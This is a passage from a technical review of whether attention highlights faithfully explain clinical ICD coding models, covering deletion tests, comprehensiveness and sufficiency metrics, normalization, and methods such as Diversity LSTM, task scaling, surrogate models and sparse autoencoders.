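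### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the two checks the names and formulas that later studies use. Their team included both Jain and Wallace. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Write x for the full text, r for the highlighted part, and m for the probability of the answer that the model chose when it had the full text. Then

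comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

As in the study that introduced AttInGrad, a faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency. The second name is confusing, but a low score means that little is lost when the model has only the highlight. (The AttInGrad study used proportional falls in probability, so its scores are on a different scale.)

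Suppose a model gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.90 and highlights the words "atrial fibrillation". Here are two invented cases, one in which the model relied on those words and one in which it relied on "coumadin" elsewhere in the note:

| The model relied on | Probability without the highlight | Probability from the highlight alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
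| "atrial fibrillation" | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| "coumadin" | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

A coder would see the same yellow words in both cases and could not tell them apart. The deletion test can.

Attention gives every word some weight, so an experimenter has to decide how many words to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. In a discharge summary of 1,485 tokens, these highlights would range from about 15 tokens to more than 700, so the average partly reflects highlights much longer than a coder would want.

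The formulas also work for passages that people have marked. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) applies them to passages that experts chose as evidence for where a patient's cancer began. The study assumes that these passages are plausible and measures whether they are faithful to the models' predictions.

In five of the ERASER datasets, DeYoung and colleagues used a transformer followed by a Bi-LSTM and an attention layer of the same type as HLAN's. These are their results for film reviews, where the model was very accurate (F1 of 0.97):

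| Words ranked by | Agreement with human evidence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises towards 1 as the marked words move to the top of the ranking. Attention matched the human evidence best but was the least comprehensive of the three real methods, though it still did far better than random on both faithfulness measures. On the other four datasets with this type of model, attention's comprehensiveness was only 0.003 to 0.024 above random, while LIME's scores ranged from 0.212 to 0.437.

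Deletion tests somewhat favor LIME, since it also works by deleting words. But gradients involve no deletion, and they still score higher than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets.

One of the datasets consists of articles about clinical trials, averaging 4,761 tokens. The model has to infer whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. DeYoung and colleagues could not run their transformer on texts this long, so they used an LSTM with fixed word vectors. Attention had a comprehensiveness of −0.002, no better than random, but its agreement with human-annotated evidence was 0.506, against 0.016 for gradients. The attention weights therefore look like a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

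This result may be an artefact of tied scores. When nearly all tokens are tied, the precision-recall curve shrinks to two points, and a straight line between them covers an area of about 0.507 on this dataset, whatever the tokens are. The attention weights may therefore have been the same for almost all tokens, which would also explain why deleting the "top" words had no effect. The model also performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.429, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that differences from random tend to be small for such models.

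### Removing sentences from HAN

Serrano and Smith (2019) ran the closest test of a hierarchical recurrent network in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They trained HAN, with its two Bi-GRUs, on questions from Yahoo Answers and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. None of the texts were clinical, and they averaged between 4 and 16 sentences, depending on the dataset.

Serrano and Smith tested only the sentence weights. After the network had processed a text, they set one sentence's weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 and recalculated the output. Without the rescaling, the document vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. They left the hidden states unchanged, so those of the other sentences kept any information from the removed sentence. The method therefore tests whether attention ranks the *hidden states* correctly, which they describe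 as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet. A network could pass this test even if the text it highlights is misleading as an explanation.

The first test compared the sentence with the largest weight to another sentence chosen at random. Removing the top sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had similar weights. This supports using attention as an explanation, but the effects were often tiny. Even when the top sentence had 0.4 more weight than the other, removing either one often had almost the same effect.

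They also counted how often each removal changed the network's answer:

| Dataset | Average sentences | Only removing the top sentence changed the answer | Neither removal changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 12.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9% | 87.7% |

In the few remaining texts, either both removals changed the answer or only the random one did. When only one removal changed the answer, it was that of the top sentence at least three quarters of the time.

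But in well over 80% of texts, the network gave the same answer without the sentence it had weighted most heavily. Serrano and Smith found this startling for such short texts. They suggest that several sentences often contain enough evidence on their own, as when a question about sport mentions sport throughout. The second Bi-GRU probably contributes too, by spreading information between sentences. The measure is also strict, because it counts only changed answers. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of the right topic from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer stays the same, although most people would call that sentence important.

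### How much must go before the answer changes?

Serrano and Smith then removed sentences one after another, starting with the one that had the largest attention weight, until the model's answer changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. For comparison, they also removed sentences at random, in order of the gradient of the predicted answer's probability with respect to each attention weight, and in order of that gradient multiplied by the weight.

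These last two rankings are close relatives of the quantities in HLAN's contribution formula. For a yes-or-no code with probability p, the gradient with respect to sentence i's weight is

∂p/∂βᵢ = p(1 − p) rᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every sentence, so ranking sentences by gradient gives the same order as ranking them by projection, and ranking them by the product gives the same order as ranking them by contribution. HAN chooses among several answers, so its formula is longer, but the idea is the same. The experiment therefore tests whether the projections that highlights leave out matter in practice.

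The earlier example of a note with three sentences shows how the order can matter. The weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the projections 0.5, 3.0 and −1.0. Give the model a bias of −0.5, so that the logit is 0.60 and it assigns the code:

| Removed | Logit after rescaling | Code assigned? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | Yes |
| A (largest weight) | 1.50 | Yes |
| A and B | −1.50 | No |
| B only (largest projection and contribution) | −0.21 | No |

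Deleting sentences in order of attention weight takes two deletions to make the model stop predicting the code, and the first deletion increases the model's confidence. A single deletion is enough when the sentences are ranked by projection or contribution instead.

In Serrano and Smith's experiment, deleting words or sentences in order of attention usually changed a model's answer sooner than deleting them in random order, but clearly later than deleting them in order of gradient. Ordering by the product of attention and gradient often changed it slightly sooner still. The experiment included 16 models with encoders, hierarchical and flat, recurrent and convolutional. In ten of them, the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer deletions outnumbered those on which the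 attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

This is stronger evidence than the low correlations that Jain and Wallace reported, because it tests both rankings on the same task and attention does worse. The low correlations showed that attention and gradients disagreed, but not which was wrong. The gradient ranking is not perfect either, and Serrano and Smith don't claim that it finds the smallest possible set.

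Under every ranking, changing the decision often required removing a surprisingly large share of the text, especially in flat networks with one attention layer over hundreds of words. The median share was at or close to 100% for some combinations of model and ranking. Serrano and Smith conclude that the items with large weights were often not the reason for the decision. This goes slightly further than the test allows, because the result would be the same if the hidden states all supported the same answer. The test does show that the network often didn't need those items to reach its answer, and that a short list of highlighted words is a poor summary of the information available to it.

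To find out why the answers were so stable, they replaced the recurrent encoder. With a convolutional encoder, in which each word's hidden state depends only on its close neighbours, flat networks changed their answers after far fewer deletions. With no encoder, they changed their answers after even fewer, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits the idea that a recurrent network spreads the evidence over many positions. Switching to convolution made much less difference in hierarchical networks, probably because a text has so few sentences that a sentence's neighbours make up much of it.

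"Is Attention Interpretable?" concludes that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". That seems right for HAN. HLAN has separate weights for each code and up to 100 chunks in a note, so its sentence weights might be a better or worse guide than HAN's. But it has the same kind of second Bi-GRU and last step, and nothing in its design makes projections equal.

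### Cutting 200 tokens from a discharge summary

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* tests clinical coding models by deleting parts of the text itself. It covers three models with label-wise attention: the convolutional CAML, the transformer PLM-ICD, and LAAT, which runs a Bi-LSTM over the whole note. LAAT scores hidden states with nearly the same formula as HLAN, so although it is not hierarchical, it is the model most similar to HLAN in any of these deletion tests on clinical notes.

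They edited the notes in two ways, keeping only the tokens with the most attention or removing those tokens and keeping the rest. They then ran the trained models on the edited notes. Their main measure was precision at 8, the share of a model's eight highest-scoring codes that are correct. These are the results on MIMIC-IV with the full set of codes:

| Model | Whole note | Only the top 200 tokens | Everything except the top 200 |
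|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 66.1% | 48.4% | 54.8% |
| LAAT | 69.0% | 60.5% | 18.7% |
| PLM-ICD | 69.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% |

In the LAAT row, the model kept most of its precision when given only about a sixth of the note, but lost nearly three quarters of it when given only the rest. The results were similar on MIMIC-III, where precision fell from 74.4% on whole notes to 65.6% with only the top 200 tokens and 21.5% without them.

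Mangled text alone is unlikely to explain why LAAT did badly without the highlighted words. LAAT did three times as well with 200 tokens taken out of their sentences, which are more mangled than a note with 200 tokens missing. The equations also raised the possibility that a weight in a recurrent network could fall on one word but draw on evidence from far away. If this had happened often, the evidence would have survived the removal of the highlighted words, but for LAAT most of it evidently did not. This result is the strongest support so far for the view that attention in a recurrent coding model points to text the model depends on.

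However, this is evidence about 200 tokens, and a coder wants five or ten. The tokens around a key phrase are probably in the top 200 too, so the test can't show whether the largest weight is on the right word or four words away. The researchers also did not remove random tokens, or tokens with large gradients, for comparison. A random sixth of the note would surely have been worse than the top 200, but we don't know whether a gradient ranking would have been better. Highlights on wrong codes are the ones that could mislead a coder, but precision at 8 only measures whether the codes are correct, not whether a wrong code disappears when its highlighted text is deleted.

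CAML did better without its top 200 tokens than with only those tokens, the reverse of LAAT. PLM-ICD was in between. The researchers think its pretraining helps it find other evidence in the rest of the note. That is plausible, and if they are right, a smaller drop in performance after deleting the top tokens is not evidence against its attention weights.

### Faithful to the model, useless to the coder?

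For the same study, people with medical training also marked evidence in 150 MIMIC-IV summaries. They marked about 36 passages per note, including drugs and indirect signs, compared with 14 by MDACE's coders. One person annotated all the notes, and a second checked some codes in 13 of them. The token F1 between the two was only 53%.

Attention matched these marks poorly. On 64 of the notes, token F1 was 3.1% for CAML, 5.0% for LAAT and 4.3% for PLM-ICD. Gemini 2-Flash, a language model that the researchers asked to quote the evidence for each code, reached 30.1%. The researchers conclude that the coding models' highlights do not align with human explanations.

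The comparison is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because the attention highlights were far too long. LAAT's highlights covered 160,732 tokens, counting each code separately, while the human evidence covered 11,428. Even if LAAT had highlighted every token in the human evidence, its F1 would have been only 13%. It highlighted 37% of those tokens. Studies that used MDACE and chose a threshold for the weights got token F1 scores above 36% for attention in similar models. Much of the difference must come from where the cutoff is set, though the datasets and the evidence also differ.

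The study's results on faithfulness and plausibility are more consistent than they look from the raw scores. A set of 200 tokens can contain the text LAAT uses for its prediction along with a lot of text that no person would mark. Someone who trims the set to match what coders mark will get a better F1, but would have to repeat the deletion test on the shorter set before calling it faithful.

The researchers then had Gemini quote the evidence in about 122,000 notes and trained PLM-ICD to put attention on the quoted words while it learned to predict the 50 most frequent codes. Coding accuracy stayed practically the same, with a micro-F1 of 73.3% compared with 73.4%. Agreement with human evidence rose by about one point, from 9.5% to 10.6% token F1 for the top 50 tokens.

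Another system, which labels passages directly with codes as a program might label names of people or places, did much better on this measure. Its F1 for whole passages was 26.5%, compared with 18.2% for Gemini, its teacher model, and 4.1% for PLM-ICD trained on equally few notes. But macro-F1 for the codes themselves fell from 61.1% to 53.5%.

The researchers did not run a new deletion test after any of this extra training. They measured whether the highlights looked more like human evidence, and found improvements that ranged from slight to large. It remains unknown whether PLM-ICD came to depend on the words that Gemini had marked, or whether the models whose attention others trained on MDACE came to depend on the words marked there.

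### Notes unlike any in training

The most common criticism of deletion tests is that a note with text removed is unlike the notes the model was trained on. If the probability of a code falls, the deleted text may have been evidence for that code, or the model may just handle unfamiliar input badly. Discharge summaries are already full of fragments and lists, so a few missing words may matter less there than in a film review, but that reasoning doesn't extend to two hundred missing words.

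The masking test that Madsen and colleagues ran on the diabetes and anaemia summaries avoids this problem by retraining. They call the full procedure Recursive ROAR, and it works like this:

1. Train a Bi-LSTM with attention and rank the words in every note by importance.
2. Replace the top 10% with a mask token, which keeps the length of the note the same.
3. Train a new model on the masked notes and measure its performance.
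4. Rank the remaining words with the new model, mask another 10%, and continue.

Each new model is trained on masked notes, so these notes are no longer unlike its training data. But the test is never applied to a single trained model on its own, so a coding department could not use it to check the highlights in its own system.

### One disease, several mentions

Repeated mentions of a disease can hide the effect of a deletion, as they can with leave-one-out importance. If a model highlights only one of several mentions of diabetes, comprehensiveness may be close to zero even if the model used that mention. Sufficiency will be excellent, since the mention alone is enough to predict the code.

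Such a highlight is enough for a coder, but not for an engineer who wants to know what would make the model drop the code. Highlights therefore need not score well on both measures for every purpose, and a study that reports only comprehensiveness will undervalue highlights that coders could use.

The fourth step of Recursive ROAR deals with the problem by ranking the words again after every round. Madsen and colleagues illustrate it with a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model may rely on "great" and ignore "liked", so a faithful ranking would put "liked" far down. Once "great" is gone, the new model has to use "liked", and a faithful ranking will move it to the top, so the next round removes it. On the diabetes summaries, the gradient measure passed the test only with this repeated ranking, because the many mentions of the disease hid the effect without it.

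Repetition also limits what one can learn from a low score, such as the one attention got on anaemia. Masking 10% at a time is coarse for a note of more than 2,000 words, and some duplicates can remain after each round.

### Scores from different models

It is tempting to read the table of coding models as a ranking, with LAAT's attention the most comprehensive and CAML's the least. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why that would be a mistake. (AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the output as one removes more and more of the text.)

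They take two toy models that each add up four inputs, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both functions output 1.0, and their coefficients explain the outputs perfectly. Removing the inputs of f₁ cumulatively, from most to least important, lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness, the average fall, is 0.75. For f₂, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.90. The explanation of f₂ scores higher only because f₂ relies mostly on one input.

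Another of their toy models behaves like a note with repeated mentions. It adds 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present and 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is. Removing x₁ alone has no effect, and no order of removal gives a comprehensiveness above 0.6. Replacing each "or" with "and", so that both inputs of a pair must be present, raises the best possible score to 0.925.

The same thing happens in real networks. Among transformers that judge short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable score averaged around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and text:

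normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is impractical for long texts, so they use an approximate search. Rescaling often changed which model ranked as most faithful. It rarely changed which explanation method did best within one model, and the rank correlations between the methods' rankings before and after rescaling were at least 0.81. They tested no clinical models, but the arithmetic in the toy examples applies to any network.

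Comparing attention with gradients inside one model, as Serrano and Smith do, is therefore fairly safe. Comparing CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD with each other is not, because CAML's small fall may mean either that its attention misses the important words or that it relies on many more of them. The difference between LAAT's results with and without its highlighted tokens doesn't depend on another model.

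Rescaling would be slow for hospital notes. The approximate search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens on a powerful graphics card, and the number of model runs grows with the square of the length. A summary of 1,485 tokens would need more than eight times as many runs, and a coding model would need a separate search for each code.

### A deletion test for HLAN

Baumel and colleagues did not try deleting text from HA-GRU's notes, and Dong and colleagues did not try it with HLAN. The 2025 study of coding rationales mentions HLAN but tests only the three models without a hierarchy. The evidence therefore has to come from HAN, a hierarchical recurrent model that was tested on other kinds of text, and LAAT, a recurrent model of clinical text that has no hierarchy. Their results don't agree especially well. HAN usually made the same prediction without its top sentence, while LAAT lost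 most of its precision without its top 200 tokens. This is surely in part because removing one sentence takes away much less than removing 200 tokens from all over a note.

HLAN splits notes into fixed chunks of 25 tokens, so deleting words without replacing them would make a deletion test misleading. Deleting three words near the start moves every later word three places earlier, and many of them end up in a different chunk with different neighbours. If the note exceeds HLAN's length limit, three words that the model had never received would also enter the input at the end. Replacing the deleted words with a neutral placeholder avoids both problems.

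With that precaution, the experiment is small. For each code that HLAN assigns, one would blank out the chunk with the largest weight, then a random chunk, then the chunk with the largest contribution βᵢ rᵢ, and record the code's probability each time. Because a deletion test needs no human evidence for comparison, it would also be worth running on the codes that HLAN assigns wrongly, which MDACE cannot score.

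## Attempts to build more faithful explanations

Attention is hard to use as an explanation in recurrent models largely because each hidden state mixes information from many words, and sometimes all the hidden states support the same answer. Several researchers have tried to fix this by changing the models. Others have derived explanations from gradients or a simpler model instead of attention. The newest medical coding systems either search the model's vectors for medical concepts or have a language model quote its evidence.

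### Keeping the word in its hidden state

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, argue that ordinary training does not require a classifier to preserve information about individual words. A Bi-LSTM trained only to distinguish acute from chronic anaemia can discard most of the information about the current word and fill the hidden state with information from elsewhere in the note.

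They tried several remedies. The simplest attaches a copy of the word's vector eₜ to its hidden state hₜ. Another, called tying, adds a penalty to the training loss when the two drift apart:

penalty = (δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

Here T is the number of words, the double bars stand for the length of a vector, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version masks 15% of the words at random and trains the network both to guess them and to classify the note. The hidden states ended up with more information about their own words, although this seems an odd way to limit mixing, since the network has to guess a masked word from its neighbours.

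To test the models, Tutek and Šnajder replaced the trained attention weights with equal or shuffled ones and measured how far F1 fell. They regard a large fall as a good sign, because it means that fewer alternative sets of weights lead to the same answers. These are the results for the anaemia summaries from MIMIC, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | F1 | Fall with equal weights | Fall with shuffled weights |
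|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bi-LSTM | 92.4 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| Copy of the word vector | 92.8 | 19.3 | 22.2 |
| Tying | 91.3 | 31.4 | 27.6 |
| Masked words | 89.7 | 35.0 | 37.7 |

The copy made little difference, presumably because the output layer doesn't have to use it. Tying lowered F1 by about one point and masking by almost three, but both made the predictions depend more on the learned weights.

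The size of these falls is hard to interpret because F1 treats only the chronic patients as positives. With a different type of attention, equal weights reduced the tied model's F1 from 91.0 to 0, meaning it identified no chronic patients. If the neutral words had slightly favoured "chronic" instead, the model would have labelled everyone chronic and kept an F1 of about 78. On the diabetes summaries, every change to the weights reduced F1 to 0, and Tutek and Šnajder left that task out of the comparison. They attributed this result to a few words that indicate diabetes very reliably, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding for diabetic patients.

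Tutek and Šnajder also calculated the probability the model would give its answer if a single position had all the attention weight, and averaged this over all positions. For news articles, the average was 0.89 in the ordinary model, so almost any word could have supported the prediction, and tying lowered it to 0.62. For anaemia, it fell only from 0.57 to 0.53. The ordinary model's average was already close to 0.5, which suggests that long discharge summaries had less of this problem.

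They did not delete words from the notes, so it remains unclear whether the tied model's predictions depend on the text it highlights. They recommend such training to anyone who wants to interpret attention, but warn that it is "by no means foolproof".

### Making hidden states less alike

Mohankumar and colleagues worked on the similarity between hidden states. They measured it with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean h̄ of all n hidden states in a text:

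conicity = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If all the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, their weighted average hardly depends on the weights. In an ordinary LSTM, conicity was 0.46 for anaemia and 0.61 for diabetes, compared with 0.02 for random vectors.

They reduced it in two ways. The Diversity LSTM has conicity as an extra term in its training loss, so the network can trade some similarity for accuracy. The Orthogonal LSTM has a fixed rule. With ĥₜ for the hidden state an ordinary LSTM would produce and m for the sum of the earlier hidden states, the new one is

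hₜ = ĥₜ − ((ĥₜ · m) / (m · m)) m

The subtraction removes the part of the new hidden state that points in the same direction as the earlier ones taken together.

| Model | Anaemia accuracy | Anaemia conicity | Diabetes accuracy | Diabetes conicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 88.5% | 0.46 | 92.3% | 0.61 |
| Diversity LSTM | 90.1% | 0.09 | 92.0% | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal LSTM | 90.2% | 0.12 | 87.1% | 0.12 |
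| No recurrent network | 88.3% | – | 85.4% | – |

The Diversity LSTM lost almost no accuracy on either clinical task. The Orthogonal LSTM lost five points on diabetes, a large drop given that labelling every patient non-diabetic would already be right about 80% of the time.

Across the datasets tested, shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions of both new models much more than those of the ordinary LSTM. Removing hidden states in order of attention also changed the new models' predictions sooner. These results are encouraging but unsurprising, because the training was meant to make the hidden states differ. They also concern hidden states rather than words, and two hidden states can point in different directions while both carry information from the same distant word.

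The comparison with gradients is more informative because it concerns the input words. In the Diversity LSTM, the Pearson correlation between attention and integrated gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.66 on anaemia and from 0.55 to 0.69 on diabetes. The correlation with plain gradients rose from 0.63 to 0.72 on anaemia and from 0.65 to 0.76 on diabetes.

Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate network to select a short set of words from which the model could still predict accurately, then measured the share of attention those words received. For diabetes, the share rose from 74% to 83%, even though the selected words made up less of the note (35%, down from 46%). For anaemia, it rose from 61% to 74%, but the selection also grew from 19% to 24% of the note, so attention per selected word stayed about the same. Only the diabetes result therefore shows a clear improvement.

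Finally, 15 computer science graduates chose between heat maps from the two models. On Yelp reviews, they preferred the Diversity LSTM's maps 72% of the time. One reason may be that the ordinary model gave 29% of its attention on these reviews to punctuation, while the Diversity LSTM gave 3%. The comparison did not include clinical notes, and a preference for one heat map is evidence only that the map is plausible.

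### A fixed score for every word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the hidden states alone and added a second number for each word. In their method, task scaling, the weighted average becomes

c = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ

The attention weight αᵢ depends on context as usual, while sᵢ is the same wherever the word appears. In the simplest version, the network learns one number for each word in the vocabulary and multiplies it by the sum of the entries in the word's vector. Two more elaborate versions let some entries count more than others. The idea comes from word-count models, which are easy to interpret because they assign each word a single coefficient.

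Of the two clinical tasks, they tested only anaemia. The simplest version lowered the Bi-LSTM's macro-F1 from 0.89 to 0.87 and the Bi-GRU's from 0.89 to 0.88. With a second type of attention, both models scored 0.87 with and without it. They then deleted words from the summaries themselves, most important first, until the model changed its answer. These are averages over five kinds of encoder, including the two recurrent ones, and both types of attention:

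| Words ranked by | Share deleted, ordinary model | Share deleted, with task scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 28% | 24% |
| Gradient for the attention weight | 13% | 2% |
| Weight multiplied by gradient | 10% | 2% |

In a summary of average length, the last row means deleting 44 words instead of 220. But attention weights alone still required deleting around 520 words, down from 610. Deleting just the word with the largest attention weight changed the answer slightly less often with task scaling (2.5% of summaries) than without it (3.0%).

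The equations account for this pattern. With rᵢ for the projection of hidden state i onto the output vector, as before, the logit is now

z = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ rᵢ + b

and its gradient with respect to αᵢ is sᵢ rᵢ. Multiplying the weight by the gradient gives αᵢ sᵢ rᵢ, which is exactly that position's contribution to the logit. The attention weight leaves out both of the other factors. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.6 and a score of 0.1, while "transfusion" has a weight of 0.2 and a score of 3, and both projections are 1. Then "the" contributes 0.06 and "transfusion" 0.60, but a heat map of the attention weights would show "the" as the more important word. Someone who adopts task scaling should therefore display contributions and not attention weights.

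Chrysostomou and Aletras report that attention with task scaling beat integrated gradients and two other methods that don't use attention, but they compared explanations of different models. When those other methods chose which words to delete, the scaled models still usually changed their answers after fewer deletions than the unscaled models. This suggests that the scaled models rely on fewer words, which makes any good explanation of them score better. Relying on fewer words may be an advantage for a coder, but it doesn't prove that attention with task scaling is the better explanation method.

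All three studies used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so their methods would need changes to work with HLAN. Keeping each word's hidden state close to the word would not stop the second Bi-GRU from mixing information across sentences, so each sentence's hidden state would also have to stay close to its own sentence vector. Task scaling would need separate scores for each code, because "insulin" should count heavily for diabetes and hardly at all for a broken hip.

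### The case for leaving attention aside

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, think that researchers should use input attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, instead of trying to make attention more faithful. They observe that most papers in the dispute are about which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed to provide this answer. They trace the whole calculation from the words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step near the end, after the model has mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

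They also distinguish two quantities that people often confuse. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how strongly the output would respond if a word's vector changed. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates how much the word that is actually there contributed:

contribution of word i ≈ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the word's vector and f is the model's output for the code. A model can be sensitive to changes at a position even when the word there adds nothing to the output. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the words. It uses special rules for LSTM layers.

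Attention is usually defended for its convenience, but Bastings and Filippova argue that gradients are convenient too, since each takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. This is nearly as true for clinical coding, though computing a separate gradient for each suggested clinical code would take about 16 backward passes for an average summary. Removing one word at a time would take almost 1,500 runs of the model, but each run would cover all the codes.

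Their conclusion that there are "no compelling reasons to use attention" is too strong, partly because the alternatives also have faults, including several listed in their paper. Methods that remove words give the model unnatural input, and other researchers have shown that some attribution methods are unreliable. A list of scores, one per word, also can't express how words interact. In "no evidence of pneumonia", the effect of "no" depends entirely on the words after it, which separate scores don't show.

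The experiments on clinical text don't clearly favor gradients over attention, and combining the two gave the best overall results in Edin and colleagues' comparison. Gradients did clearly better than attention in Serrano and Smith's hierarchical networks, but those were not clinical models.

The argument also depends on the user. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may be useful to someone with a different goal, and cite an experiment in which attention trained on human evidence helped people finish a task faster. A coder who needs to find a phrase quickly is more like those people than like a developer.

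### A simpler model that imitates CAML

Wood-Doughty and colleagues explained a complex coding model, DR-CAML, by training a simple one to copy it. DR-CAML is a version of CAML that also learns from the official descriptions of the codes. For each of 8,922 codes, they trained a linear regression on the words in a note to predict the logarithm of DR-CAML's probability, without using the codes that the hospital had assigned. The regression's coefficients serve as the explanation because it adds them up to make its prediction.

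LIME also fits a linear model, but it fits a new one for each prediction, using artificially altered notes. The stand-in model learns from real notes and gives each word one coefficient per code for the whole dataset, which an engineer can inspect. It also requires only the original model's outputs, so it could be used with a commercial system whose internals are secret.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well the stand-in reproduced DR-CAML's outputs on new notes. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression directly on the hospital's codes:

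| Agreement with DR-CAML | Logistic regression | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.195 | 0.794 |
| Micro-AUC | 0.936 | 0.995 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.353 | 0.416 |

The AUC of 0.995 is less impressive than it seems, because most of the nearly nine thousand codes are irrelevant to any given patient and even the logistic regression ranks them well. An F1 of 0.416 means that the two models often disagree about which codes to assign. Wood-Doughty and colleagues think part of the gap arises because the stand-in's outputs are not true probabilities, so a threshold of 0.5 does not suit them. They sensibly suggest checking first whether the two models agree on the prediction in question.

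Even if the stand-in agreed perfectly with DR-CAML, its explanations could be wrong, because two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose DR-CAML relies only on mentions of atrial fibrillation and recognises a dozen abbreviations for it. The stand-in has too few examples of the rarer abbreviations, but many patients whose notes contain them take coumadin, so it learns a large coefficient for "coumadin". It then predicts DR-CAML's output well, but its explanation includes a word that DR-CAML did not use. Deleting "coumadin" from the note and running DR-CAML again would reveal the mistake.

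To assess plausibility, the team had hoped to reuse the physician's ratings from the 2018 study of CAML, but the surviving files no longer recorded which method had produced which snippet. They therefore trained a classifier to predict the physician's ratings. It rated 65 of the stand-in's 99 snippets informative, compared with 48 for DR-CAML and 44 for CAML, but it was right about only 67% of held-out ratings. When they allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the range for the stand-in (39 to 59) overlapped heavily with the range for DR-CAML (34 to 52). The results suggest that the stand-in's snippets are about as plausible as DR-CAML's, but not reliably better.

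The stand-in could also replace DR-CAML for assigning codes, and its explanations would then be faithful by definition. However, its micro-F1 against the hospital's codes was 0.326, compared with 0.536 for DR-CAML, a drop that few coding departments would accept.

### Medical concepts inside a coding model

*Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) starts from an example in which the transformer PLM-ICD put a large attention weight on the word "and" for a postoperative wound infection. The word itself is useless as evidence, but its vector may hold information from the surrounding text, as a recurrent hidden state does.

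To find out what the vector held, they used dictionary learning. A small network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each token's vector x as a sum of entries from a learned list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₆₁₄₄d₆₁₄₄

Each dₖ is a fixed direction called a feature, fₖ is that feature's strength in this token, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one token. A person can then guess what a feature represents from the tokens where it is strongest. One feature is strong at "afib" and "atrial fibrillation" throughout the notes. The vector at "and" contained a feature for wounds that fail to heal.

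This deals with mixing more directly than any of the changes to recurrent models, because it shows what a highlighted position contains. A coder could see "and" together with the label "failure of wound healing". But the label does not show where in the note that information came from, so the coder would still have to find the passage.

Wu and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing features from the highlighted tokens. They recorded the fall in the probability of the top code and the total change in all the other codes, since a precise explanation should affect only the code it explains:

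| Removed from highlighted tokens | Fall in top code | Change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.628 | 0.318 |
| Whole tokens | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |

Principal components are the directions in which the vectors vary most, and these need not correspond to medical concepts. The dictionary has the best ratio, but the margin is so small that removing its features is hardly more precise than removing the tokens altogether. When the researchers instead kept only the features, the results were mixed, and randomly generated vectors did at least as well as the attention highlights. The researchers say this raises further questions.

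A test with stop words gave stronger results. It used 12,891 words such as "and" that had received a lot of attention for some code. A word counted as explained if the code was among the ten most closely linked to one of the word's strong features. The dictionary explained 91% of the words, principal components 53% and random directions 37%. The links come from removing features and observing which codes change, so they reflect the model's behaviour and not just a doctor's expectations.

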